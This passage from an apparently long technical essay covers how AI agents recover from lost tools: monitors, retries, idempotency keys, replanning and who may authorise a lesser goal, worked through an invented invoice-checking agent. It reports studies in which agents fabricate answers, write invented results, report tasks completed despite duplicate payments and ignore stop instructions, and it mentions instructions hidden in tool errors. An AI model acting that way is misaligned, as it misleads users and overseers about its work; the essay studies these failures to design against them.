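The two studies' results on reasoning seem to conflict, but they come from different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues found that the same models fabricated more, 25.6% compared with 17.3%, when they had to act without writing out their reasoning first. Kraishan compared different models and found that reasoning models detected faults less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. Kraishan's measure may also have missed faults that reasoning models detected but mentioned only in their hidden reasoning.

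### What a monitor can catch

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that watches the agent. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can advise the agent up to five times. It also checks the final answer, mostly with ordinary code:

- If the answer is a total, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
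- Code looks for the answer's main values in the tools' outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
- If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate it.
- The monitoring model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. An earlier version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and 39 of its 118 objections were to correct answers.

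With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, gave fewer correct answers, down by 5.7 points, though it also fabricated less. Some of the overall improvement may have come from the monitor's instructions, which covered how to handle each class of fault in the test.

On incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never activated because no error had appeared. The checks on the final answer have the same weakness. If half the rows are missing, code that recalculates the total from the remaining half will confirm the wrong answer.

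To catch this fault, an agent needs information about what the complete data should look like, such as a separate count of the rows or the closing balance of an account. Kraishan recommends validating a tool's output as it enters the agent's context, which would also stop wrong values from affecting later steps.

### Rebuilding a lost measurement

A system has redundancy if it can obtain the same information, or do the same job, in more than one way. This doesn't require a spare part. In the ship example of Blanke and colleagues, the controller can work out the lost shaft speed from the propeller's thrust in four steps:

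1. The ship still measures its own speed, so the controller can calculate how quickly that speed is changing.
2. The ship's speed determines the water resistance on the hull.
3. Resistance and acceleration together show how much thrust the propeller must be producing.
4. Thrust depends on the ship's speed, the angle of the propeller blades and the speed of the shaft. The first two are known, so the controller can solve for the third.

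The controller could also estimate shaft speed by adding up its changes over time, but this fails if it starts only after the fault, because the controller doesn't know the starting speed. An estimate that was already running before the fault could still be useful. Similarly, an agent that loses its connection can use a copy of last week's records only if someone saved one beforehand.

Redundancy can also take too much energy to use. In an example with four actuators, Staroswiecki finds that ten combinations, including the full set, can still control the system, but only six can do so within the energy limit.

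### Applying this to the invoices

The invoice agent has lost its bank connection with 500 invoices left. It finds that the bank emails statements to the company's accounts mailbox, which the agent has permission to read. The statements cover 300 of the 500 invoices. None of the agent's remaining sources has bank records for the other 200, so it cannot check them.

Before relying on the statements, the agent should make sure that they are a valid substitute. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, set out five conditions that evidence must meet to refute a tool's false report, and these also work as tests of a replacement source:

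- **Authority.** The source must be at least as authoritative as the one it replaces. A bank statement passes, but the company's own ledger does not, because it can list a payment that never left the bank.
- **Entity.** The record must concern the same thing. Two suppliers may charge the same amount, so a matching amount is not enough without a name or reference number.
- **Scope.** It must cover the right period. A payment made after the statement's closing date will look as if it never happened.
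- **Independence.** The fault must not have affected it. A file that the faulty connection exported last week would fail this test.
- **Sufficiency.** It must be detailed enough to settle the question. A list of individual payments is, but a monthly total is not.

The agent also has to check a tool's result before relying on it. He et al. ran 1,191 trials with faults in simulated shop and airline tasks. In one type of fault, a tool reported that it had changed a flight booking when it hadn't, which the agent could discover by reading the booking again. Across all the faults, agents relied on false information in 44 runs where evidence against it also appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27 it appeared afterwards, when the agent might already have told the customer that the flight had been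 changed.

If checking an invoice against a statement also uses 5,000 tokens, the 300 checks will use 1.5 million of the remaining 2.5 million. The agent will have a million tokens left, but more computation can't produce the missing bank records.

### What to establish before replanning

The answers below continue the invented example.

| Question | The invoice agent's answer |
|---|---|
| What failed, and what is the evidence? | The bank connection. Every request now returns an error. |
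| Is it a defect or someone's decision? | A defect, as far as the agent can tell. The message reports a lost connection, not a refusal. |
| Is it temporary or permanent? | Unknown. Five attempts over an hour have failed, so the agent plans as if the connection will not return. |
| Could earlier results be wrong? | Probably not. A sample of the 700 finished invoices matches the emailed statements. |
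| What still works? | The mailbox, the invoice files and the company's ledger. The agent has tested each with a question it could already answer. |
| What can replace the lost information? | Bank statements for 300 invoices and nothing adequate for 200. |
| Are the objective and the constraints still in the context? | Yes, including the rule against unapproved payments. |
| What budget remains? | 2.5 million tokens according to the harness, of which the 300 checks need 1.5 million. |
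| What could someone else find out? | Whether an employee has the missing statements, and when the bank expects to restore the connection. |

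## Changing the actions while keeping the goal

An agent that knows what it has lost should look for the smallest change to its actions that still achieves the objective. It can retry the same call, correct the call, substitute another tool, repair the plan or make a new plan. The later options usually use more resources and put more finished work at risk.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
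|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault is probably temporary, and repeating the call does no harm | Paying twice, or spending the budget on a tool that never comes back |
| Correct the call | The error message names what is wrong with the request | Altering the request until it asks a different question |
| Substitute a tool | Another permitted tool supplies the same information or does the same job | The substitute covers less or is less reliable |
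| Repair the plan | Only some of the remaining steps depend on the lost part | Keeping steps whose assumptions no longer hold |
| Plan afresh | The loss undermines most of the plan | Repeating finished work or forgetting a constraint |

The agent can skip any response that its diagnosis rules out. For example, if the error message shows that a tool no longer exists, retrying is pointless.

### When to stop retrying

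Each failed retry makes it less likely that the fault is temporary. Let p be the initial probability that the fault is temporary, and let s be the probability that a retry succeeds if it is temporary. If the fault is permanent, every retry fails.

A temporary fault produces n failed retries in a row with probability (1 − s)^n, and a permanent fault produces them with probability 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

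P(temporary after n failed retries) = p(1 − s)^n / [p(1 − s)^n + (1 − p)]

If p = 0.8 and s = 0.5, then after three failed retries the numerator is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 and the denominator is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the probability is one third. Multiplying this by s gives a one-in-six chance that the next retry succeeds.

| Failed retries | Probability that the fault is temporary | Chance that the next retry succeeds |
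|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

How many times to retry depends on how many tokens a retry uses and how many a success would save. If a retry uses 1,000 tokens, and finding and testing a substitute would use 5,000, a retry is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. The agent should therefore retry three times and then switch to a substitute. Later retries can't be worthwhile either, because the chance of success keeps falling.

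The designer has to estimate p and s from experience with each kind of error. For example, "too many requests" justifies a high p. The formula also treats retries as independent, which is wrong when an agent retries five times in one second during an hour-long outage. Longer waits between attempts make each failure more informative, so after five failed attempts over an hour, the invoice agent can reasonably plan without the bank connection.

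Retrying doesn't help if the cause of a failure lies outside the failed call. *OrchestraBench* (2026) introduced five kinds of failure into a chain of arithmetic steps carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each kind was tested in 30 runs. When the cause was misleading material in the context, conflicting results from other agents or an action taken too early, no run reached the right final answer. Retrying reproduced the error and delayed its detection. This was to be expected, because the experimenters left the cause in place during the retries, but real agents face the same situation whenever the wrong information is in their own record.

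### Retries that repeat a payment

The calculation assumes that a failed retry wastes only tokens and time, which is true of reading a bank record but not of making a payment. When a payment request times out, it may have failed, still be on its way, or have gone through without showing up in the account yet. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that a retry completes the task in the first case but creates a duplicate payment in the other two. It therefore tests each retry decision against all the situations consistent with what the agent could see, so that a lucky retry doesn't score as well as a justified one.

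An obvious precaution is to check for the payment before trying again. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested whether agents do this when an error doesn't reveal whether the action took effect. The weaker of their 16 models failed 34% of the tasks they had passed without the fault. The same model could check first in one run and retry blindly in another.

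Checking before a retry prevents duplicates only if the first attempt's effect is already visible. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials with nine models on simulated services for billing, email, social media and similar work, and instructed the models to perform every action exactly once. When a request had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of trials and weaker ones in 18%. When the request was still on its way, the strongest models created duplicates in 56% of trials, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%.

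Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of a delayed request. After a payment request times out, it may never go through, or it may go through in ten minutes, and the account looks the same until then. An agent that completes the task in the first case must eventually pay again, perhaps after five minutes. It will do the same in the second case, because it has seen exactly the same things, and the customer will pay twice. Waiting solves this only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish one.

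The better solution is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. The service carries out the action for each key at most once, so the agent can safely resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer. When Li let every service accept keys, agents attached them in 98% of trials and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicate cases, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

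*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes one way to build a key, by combining the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. The harness should save the key with the request, because recalculating it in a later time window would produce a different key, and the bank would treat the retry as a second payment.

The key is optional in some payment systems. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a checkout protocol whose ordinary web interface requires a key. Its version for the Model Context Protocol accepts purchases without one, so sending a request twice can duplicate both the payment and the order.

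If the invoice agent had approval for one payment of $400, a blind retry could break the rule against unapproved payments, since nobody approved a second one. The agent might not tell the company about the duplicate, either. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, Li's agents reported the task as completed.

### Correcting the call or replacing the tool

Some errors show the agent how to correct its request. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives the example of an edit that fails because the agent didn't specify the text to replace. The agent needs to add the missing text and call the tool again.

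Correcting a rejected tool call can also change what the agent is asking for. Suppose a bank tool rejects a request for a year of transactions because it allows only one month at a time. If the agent then requests January and the call succeeds, it still needs the other eleven months.

If no correction works, the agent needs another tool, and finding one can be the hardest part. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 830 questions about databases, with 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question had at least two solutions that shared no functions, one using a single function and the other combining several. The test disabled the first suitable function the agent tried, notified the agent and left another solution available.

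Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly without a fault and 41.1% with one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.4%, and three open models lost similar shares of theirs. In 53 to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen 2.5 had just the three relevant functions in its context and nothing to search, the fault reduced its accuracy only slightly. A harness that lists approved substitutes for each tool would remove much of this search.

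These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and shopping. Each task has one version without a fault and four with faults, one for each combination of announced or silent and temporary or permanent.

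An agent recovers in ToolMaze if it retries past a temporary fault, takes another route, or stops when no route exists. With a prompt that warned them about possible faults, the nine models had these average recovery rates (the silent ones follow from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report):

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

In both cases in the top row, the agent knows about the fault, so the difference between them shows how hard replanning is. Retrying is easy, but recovery falls by more than half when the agent has to find another route or recognise that there is none. The models did best on tasks with a simple choice of substitutes, and worse when several routes interacted.

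Zhu and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve this by themselves. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. The ratio between these gains, 3.66, is rough because it compares two different measures across six models from different families. Still, the evidence suggests that measuring success on fault-free tasks is a poor substitute for testing recovery directly.

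Li notes that benchmarks like ToolMaze don't record whether an action reported as failed took effect, so an agent could score well even if it paid for something twice. ToolMaze also counts taking another route as recovery after permanent faults such as "Access Forbidden" and "Account Suspended", even though someone may have chosen to block access.

### Repairing the plan or starting again

Replacing one tool often affects later steps. The agent can keep the steps that still work and change the rest (plan repair), or it can write a new plan from its current situation.

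*Plan Stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared repairing a plan with planning afresh, using planning software that works with formally defined actions. It measured stability by counting the steps removed from the old plan and the steps added to make the new one, so replacing one step with two others gives a difference of three. Repair produced more stable plans than planning afresh, and could produce them faster.

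Keeping the plan stable matters when other people have relied on it. A manager may have approved particular steps, or a colleague may have prepared files for them. A new plan could achieve the same objective but require new approvals and files. But a repaired plan can keep a sequence of steps that made sense only with the lost tool and is now inefficient.

The invoice agent has little reason to start again. It can keep its 700 finished checks and use the emailed statements for the invoices they cover. But if the agent discovered that the bank connection had been returning wrong amounts all along, most of its finished work would be worthless and a new plan would make sense. The new plan should start from a list of the actions the agent has already taken, especially ones such as payments, or the agent may repeat them.

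*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that classifies each fault and tries a local repair suited to it. The harness waits and retries after a timeout, repairs malformed requests, retrieves out-of-date documents again, and compares contradictory evidence with an independent source. It replans only when these repairs don't fit or have failed. Every attempt counts against a fixed budget, and the harness checks the result before continuing.

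In a simulation with 100 tasks, Babu and Agrawal gave this system and two simpler ones the same number of recovery attempts:

| Recovery attempts allowed | Response matched to the fault | Plan afresh every time | Retry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Diagnosis helped most when attempts were scarce. In a separate test, removing the part that classified faults reduced success from 99.3% to 95.7%.

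The simulation is weak evidence about real agents because it used no language model. It also drew new faults for each attempt, so a simple retry could often get past an "unavailable" tool. This made retrying look more effective than it would be against permanent faults. In a small test with a live model, all three systems completed every task, so the results don't show which is better.

### How often to reconsider a plan

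An agent could also reconsider its plan when nothing has failed, in case circumstances have changed. Each review takes time and tokens, so the question is how often to do one.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. Their agents moved around a simulated grid where holes appeared, and earned points by reaching each hole before it disappeared. Bold agents finished their current plan before making another, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the grid changed and how long planning took.

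Bold agents did well when the grid changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the grid changed quickly and planning took little time, because they gave up sooner on holes that had disappeared. Bold agents improved if they also reconsidered their plans when something relevant happened, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared.

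The invoice task resembles the slow grid because past payments rarely change. Its agent can follow its plan until an event gives it reason to reconsider, such as a tool failure, a budget cut or a new instruction from the company.

Events can also come too often. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, studied agents that control robots, mostly in simulation. A language model that replans for a robot has to read a growing history of observations and failures. This makes replanning slower, and the delay can itself cause problems that trigger more replanning. Their controller, BRACE, normally allows a new plan only if three conditions hold:

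- Something has happened that could justify replanning.
- At least δ steps have passed since the last replanning.
- At least ω steps have passed since the plan last changed.

The second condition prevents the agent from replanning immediately, and the third gives a new plan time to work. If failures continue, BRACE can relax both limits. Designers who use this scheme should also let urgent events, such as a withdrawn permission, bypass the waiting periods.

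In a simulated navigation task with a deadline of 2.5 seconds for each replanning, BRACE reduced the rate of missed deadlines from 85.5% to 4.7%, and the agent always reached its destination with or without it. In a harder task with robot arms, agents using BRACE succeeded in 80% of runs, while agents with a fixed plan or unrestricted replanning failed.

Most of the speed gain appears to come from another part of the system, which removed 62 to 92% of the tokens the model had to read across the main tests. The results therefore support reducing the compute used for each replanning more clearly than they support any particular waiting period.

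### What the model and the harness each contribute

Li's experiments separate the causes of duplicates most clearly because they varied the model, the harness and the tools independently. When an agent could check what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. A better model can be more careful, but it can't detect a request that is still in transit. When checking couldn't establish what had happened, the design of the tools, mainly whether they accepted keys, accounted for 81% of the explained variation.

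The same model behaved almost identically in three commercial harnesses and a minimal one. Harnesses that handle errors alike will produce similar results, so this doesn't make harness design irrelevant. When Li added automatic retries that the model couldn't see, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. When keys were available for every action and ordinary code always attached them, the share rose to 99%.

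A harness also determines how the model receives an error. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open models. In their first study, five of six models retried a call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time when the error stayed in the tool's result. The same five almost always acted correctly when the software removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in the user's message instead.

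Such a change needs testing because the sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept calling tools under the new arrangement after errors it could not fix, even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in none of 60 cases, but it stopped in 59 of 60 when the software added a new user message after the failed call.

Woo and colleagues then built a version that kept the failed call in the conversation and added advice after it. On ToolMaze tasks with announced faults, this raised success by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The software had to infer the kind of fault from the error text, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the announced errors in ToolMaze. Software that was given the kind of fault scored a further 17 to 19 points higher, so tools that label their own errors clearly may help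 as much as presenting those errors better.

The effect was clearest in a small test with a coding agent that had no permission to use a data service. With the added note, the agent made one request and then reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, one version of the agent averaged 7.7 requests and wrote a file of invented results in 33% of runs, while another averaged 3.8 requests and did so in 50%.

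Written instructions can make a similar difference. The warning that Zhu and colleagues added to the ToolMaze prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success on tasks with faults from 21.9% to 42.0%, still well below the 77.0% it achieved without faults. By comparison, Kraishan's instruction to check every result achieved nothing. One likely reason is that ToolMaze's silent faults include physically impossible values and irrelevant answers, which a model can recognise if it checks, while Kraishan's wrong values were plausible.

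Advice from the harness can also cause harm. For temporary errors, Woo and colleagues give the model a note that a retry "is expected to succeed", which is dangerous if the call makes a payment and has no idempotency key. They recommend restricting this advice to calls that are safe to repeat. Their method also copies the tool's error text into a user message, which models treat as more authoritative, so an attacker who controls a tool could hide instructions in an error.

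## Choosing a lesser goal, and who may choose it

Sometimes an agent can't achieve its objective with what it has left, even by retrying, substituting a tool or making a new plan. It then needs a lesser objective that it can achieve and that the people who set the task would still want. Engineers and planning researchers have good methods for finding achievable objectives, but they differ on who may choose one.

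### Lowering the commands to a damaged aircraft

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2005), in *Managing Performance Degradation in Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, simulated an aircraft that loses most of the use of one control surface. The ailerons on the wings mainly roll the aircraft, and the rudder on the tail mainly turns its nose. The controller had to hold two angles, the bank angle (how far the wings tilt) and the sideslip angle (how far the nose points away from the direction of flight). Eight seconds into the simulation, either the ailerons or the rudder lost 75% of their effect. Once the controller had identified the faulty surface, it switched to smaller commands:

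| | Bank angle | Sideslip angle |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 8° | 3° |
| Aileron fault | 4° | 0.3° |
| Rudder fault | 1° | 0.6° |

Zhang and colleagues also simulated the aileron fault with the original commands. To hold the original angles, the weakened ailerons would have had to stay beyond their 15-degree limit from the fault onward. When the simulation enforced the limit, the aircraft stayed stable but followed neither its normal response nor the reduced one, so keeping the original objective gave a worse result than lowering it.

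An agent can make the same mistake. If the invoice agent still tries to produce a result for every invoice when it has no bank records for some, the company gets neither a complete check nor a reliable partial one.

The controller reduces performance in two ways. It uses smaller commands, which change the angles at which the aircraft settles, and a slower reference model, which changes how quickly it reaches them. A reference model is a set of equations for how the aircraft should respond to a command, and the controller tries to make the aircraft follow it. A fast model requires large, rapid movements that a damaged control surface may not be able to make. The bank angle settles about a third as fast as normal in the model for an aileron fault, and about a quarter as fast in the model for a rudder fault.

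A sudden change of command could itself push the control surfaces to their limits, so the controller moves to the new command gradually:

r(k) = (1 − ρ) · r(k − 1) + ρ · r_f

Here r(k) is the command at step k, r_f is the new command, and ρ (rho) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the pace. Taking ρ = 0.5 as an illustration, the bank command after an aileron fault changes as follows:

- Step 1: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 degrees
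- Step 2: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 degrees
- Step 3: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 degrees

Each step removes half of the remaining difference. With ρ = 0.25, the first three commands would be 7, 6.25 and about 5.7 degrees. With ρ = 1, the command would drop to 4 degrees at once.

This works because every angle between 8 and 4 degrees is a usable command. Many of an agent's objectives have no intermediate values. The invoice agent can check a payment against bank records or against the company's ledger, but there is no standard in between.

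Zhang and colleagues keep the design simple by using one reduced model for each control surface, however severe the fault. But a fixed reduction can give up more performance than necessary. Even after the 75% aileron fault, the control signals settled at smaller values than before, so the aircraft could probably have held a somewhat larger bank angle.

As with the damaged pump, whether the smaller commands count as goal revision depends on the wording of the objective. The aircraft still flew under control but did not bank at 8 degrees, so the commands count as a revision only if the objective specified that bank angle.

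### How planners choose between goals

The aircraft had one reduced pair of commands for each fault, so the controller did not have to choose. Usually several lesser goals are possible, and a planner has to compare them.

*Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) covers tasks with more goals than the available time and resources allow, such as scheduling the Hubble telescope, which receives far more observation requests than it can carry out. Most planning software at the time took a fixed set of goals and failed unless one plan could achieve them all. An oversubscription planner also takes a value for each goal and looks for the most valuable set it can achieve.

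Smith gives the example of a Mars rover that is next to a rock and has four units of energy. Sampling the rock uses three units and photographing it uses one. Driving to a second rock and photographing it uses three. So the rover can either sample and photograph the first rock or photograph both rocks. The better choice depends on whether the scientists would rather have a sample or a second photograph.

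Two goals can need less energy together than the sum of what each needs alone. Suppose the rover starts four units away from either rock and has eight units of energy. Sampling the first rock then uses seven units, and photographing either rock uses five. Adding the figures for any two of these goals gives at least ten units, but that counts the four-unit drive twice, and the rover makes it only once. The rover has enough energy to sample and photograph the first rock, which uses 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 units, or to photograph both rocks, which uses 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8, including two units to drive between them.

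A simple method is to consider goals in order of importance and keep each one that still fits within the remaining resources. According to Smith, this works reasonably well when the order in which goals are pursued doesn't affect the resources they need. That order does matter for the rover, so Smith's method first solves a simplified routing problem, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of petrol tries to collect as much prize money as possible from different cities. A full planner then uses the solution as a guide to which goals to attempt and in what order.

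None of this works until someone has listed the goals and put a value on each, which people may not be able to do in advance. Smith later argued in *Planning as an Iterative Process* that planning for missions like the Mars rovers should be part of an iterative process that begins before the goals are settled. This would suit people who can't say how much they would value a lesser result until they see the options.

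Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, gave the agent more freedom. In goal-driven autonomy, an agent that observes something unexpected looks for an explanation, generates goals in response and decides which to pursue. For example, if a supply convoy meets an unidentified ship, the agent might turn the convoy back, or hold it in place while an escort investigates, even though its original order was only to deliver the supplies. They tested such an agent, called ARTUE, in a Navy training simulation. It performed well, and each of its components contributed.

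The goal lifecycle describes in more detail what can happen to a goal. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) tests a version in which an agent formulates a goal, selects it, expands it into a plan and monitors the results. If something goes wrong, the agent can repair the plan, make a new one, defer the goal or formulate a different goal. It drops a goal that it has achieved or cannot achieve, and each goal has its own tests for both conditions.

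Deferring a goal is often better than dropping it, because a deferred goal stays in the agent's memory and the agent can resume it later. The 200 invoices that the invoice agent can't check could wait until the bank connection returns.

Rizzo and colleagues tested the value of new goals with a simulated boat that had to rescue 18 tsunami survivors, two at a time. Waves could knock passengers back into the sea, and one version of the boat's agent could adopt the goal of returning for them. With unlimited time, this version took longer but saved many more people than a version without the goal whenever waves covered at least 10% of the area. When the mission ended after 1,000 time steps, the two versions saved almost the same share of survivors. A new goal is therefore worth adopting only if enough time or budget remains to pursue it.

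Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, review methods that change the task itself. They object that oversubscription planners need every acceptable goal in advance, and that the goal-driven autonomy studies they covered don't explicitly evaluate several alternative goals. Their own earlier method generates new goals while the agent is working and scores each by its distance from the original goal, its consistency with the actions already taken and the cost of the plan to achieve it.

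Their example is a truck that has to deliver two packages and has used more fuel than expected. It could deliver only one package, or it could unload both at a location called D, which they consider a reasonable compromise between the destinations and the remaining fuel. Whether it is reasonable depends on whether the customers can get to D. Suppose D is 2 kilometres from each address, and a package left on the truck would end up 10 kilometres from its address. Unloading both at D leaves the packages a total of 4 kilometres short, compared with 10 if the truck delivers only one, so D is closer to the original goal. But if neither customer can get to D, delivering one package is better because it satisfies at least one customer.

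Pozanco and colleagues also find that most planners can't compare a change of goal with other changes, such as adding a new action. For an agent at work, this comparison may matter more than the choice between lesser goals. If an employee can send the invoice agent the missing bank statements, the agent can keep the whole original goal.

### Three positions on who may change the goal

Control engineers generally leave changes of objective to people, as in the scheme of Blanke and colleagues. This suits a factory where the operators have several minutes to decide, but not an aircraft that has just lost the use of its ailerons. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the engineers chose the smaller commands beforehand, so people still made the decision even though nobody approves it when the fault occurs. Neither arrangement covers a loss that nobody has foreseen and that leaves no time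 to ask.

Even when people are available, an agent can ask them too many questions. Wolverton (2004) warned in *Prioritizing Planning Decisions in Real-World Plan Authoring* that planning software can overwhelm its users by leaving them too many decisions. An employee asked separately about each of 200 invoices may approve them all without reading them.

Researchers who work on goal reasoning let the agent change its goals, because designers can't specify the right goal for every situation, but the designer still limits which goals it can choose. Rizzo and colleagues write that the designer typically sets the initial goals, and the boat in their experiments can adopt only goals for which the designer has written a method: delivering survivors, rescuing them, searching for people who have fallen off and surveying the coast. All of these contribute to saving people, and the experimenters could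 measure success by counting the survivors at the base.

The invoice agent has no agreed measure of this kind, because the company hasn't said why it wants the check. A language-model agent can also propose any goal it can put into words, whereas the boat is limited to its designer's methods. Good results in these simulations are therefore weak evidence that a language-model agent would choose goals its users accept.

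*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) goes further and derives the goals from an agent's capabilities. It uses a list of capabilities and rules for combining them. In its example of booking a trip to Paris, the system can book a flight only after comparing prices and checking visa requirements, and it can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel. Software starts with the capabilities the system already has and applies the rules until nothing new can be reached. Every capability reached is a possible goal. When a tool becomes unavailable, the software repeats the calculation and removes the goals that depended on that tool.

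This is a fast way to find out what an agent can still achieve, but it doesn't show what anyone wants. If the visa check is unavailable in the Paris example, the system can no longer book a flight or issue an itinerary. It can still book a hotel and recommend local activities, so both stay on the list of goals, although a traveller who can't get to Paris has little use for either.

Spera's evidence doesn't address this problem. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that required several capabilities at once. This supports the use of rules that combine capabilities, but the study didn't ask whether users would accept the goals that remain after a loss. (Spera has a provisional patent on the methods.)

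The framework is more useful for its treatment of prohibitions. The designer specifies a set of capabilities that the system must never reach, and a loss does not change this set. Spera proves that two parts of a system that are safe alone can reach something forbidden together, so checking each part separately isn't enough. For example, a tool that prepares payments and a tool that approves them could together make a payment that no person has approved. In this framework, losing a tool never makes anything new reachable, but adding a substitute can. An agent that replaces a lost tool should therefore have the new combination checked against the prohibitions.

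### When an agent may drop a goal

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) say that an agent can drop a goal it is committed to only if it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the original reason for it no longer applies. Difficulty is not one of these conditions, so an agent that drops a goal because the work has become slow or expensive was never committed to it in this sense.

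The invoice agent has clearly not achieved its goal. It also can't conclude that the reason for the goal no longer applies. Even if it learned that an audit had been cancelled, it wouldn't know whether the audit was why the company wanted the check. The only remaining ground for giving up the goal is that it has become impossible.

These conditions depend on what the agent believes, so an agent with a wrong diagnosis can still satisfy them. They also don't specify for whom the goal must be impossible. If an employee has the missing statements, the agent can't check the 200 invoices, but the company still can.

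A second experiment by Rizzo and colleagues shows why this difference matters. Two simulated aircraft, one slow and one fast, had to survey 15 areas before various deadlines. If an aircraft couldn't survey an area in time, it could report the dropped goal to a central controller, which could assign the area to the other aircraft. When the researchers made it harder for messages to get through, the controller reassigned fewer goals and the aircraft surveyed a smaller share of the ground. If an agent drops a goal without telling anyone, the goal is lost even if someone else could have achieved it.

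The conditions for dropping a goal also don't determine which goal the agent should adopt instead. Even if nobody could fully check the 200 invoices, that would not authorise the agent to compare them with the company's ledger and call the task complete.

### A working rule

Much of the disagreement about authority disappears if finding a lesser goal and adopting it are also treated as separate steps. An agent can safely search for as many lesser goals as its budget allows, using any of the methods above. Before adopting one, it should follow this rule:

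1. If the people in charge have already authorised a lesser goal for this kind of loss, adopt it and report the change.
2. If the change would relax the objective in a way nobody has authorised, ask first.
3. If the change would break a constraint on conduct, don't make it. A loss never relaxes such a constraint, and only someone with authority over it can.

To apply the rule, the agent has to recognise when changing its method has also changed its objective. One test is whether it could still truthfully report the result in the words of the original request. The company asked for a check against its bank records. An agent that checks against emailed bank statements has done that, but one that checks against the company's own ledger has not. An agent that ignores small differences can't truthfully say it reported every mismatch.

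The agent also has to distinguish the objective from the constraints on its conduct. A requirement is a constraint if the agent could satisfy it by doing nothing, as with "pay nothing without approval" or "use no more than 6 million tokens". Doing nothing would not satisfy "finish by Friday", so a deadline is part of the objective, and the agent may ask to extend it.

The third part of the rule is strict because a loss often creates a reason to break a constraint. While the bank connection works, the invoice agent has nothing to gain from paying anyone. But if the connection fails and the bank sells copies of old statements for $15 each, a payment would help the agent finish its task. If the agent could weigh the payment rule against the unfinished invoices, it would be most likely to break the rule when it had a reason to pay.

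Strict rules can do harm in an emergency, but people can write exceptions into them beforehand. Aviation rules, for example, let a pilot depart from them in an emergency. The company could similarly let its agent spend up to $50 on missing records. Without an exception like this, the agent has to ask for approval.

A useful advance authorisation specifies when it applies, how far it goes and what the agent should do. The company might write: "If bank records for up to 5% of the invoices are still unavailable after an hour of attempts, list those invoices and finish the report. Above 5%, ask." The hour of attempts discourages the agent from choosing the easier goal too soon, and the 5% limit stops it from applying the instruction to a much larger loss. Values can also serve as an authorisation. When scientists assign values to a rover's goals, they authorise the planner to choose between them.

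Such instructions will sometimes fit badly. Five percent of 1,200 invoices is 60, and if these were the 60 largest, the company would probably want to be asked. It could also limit their total amount, but no set of instructions will cover every case.

### Applying the rule to the 200 invoices

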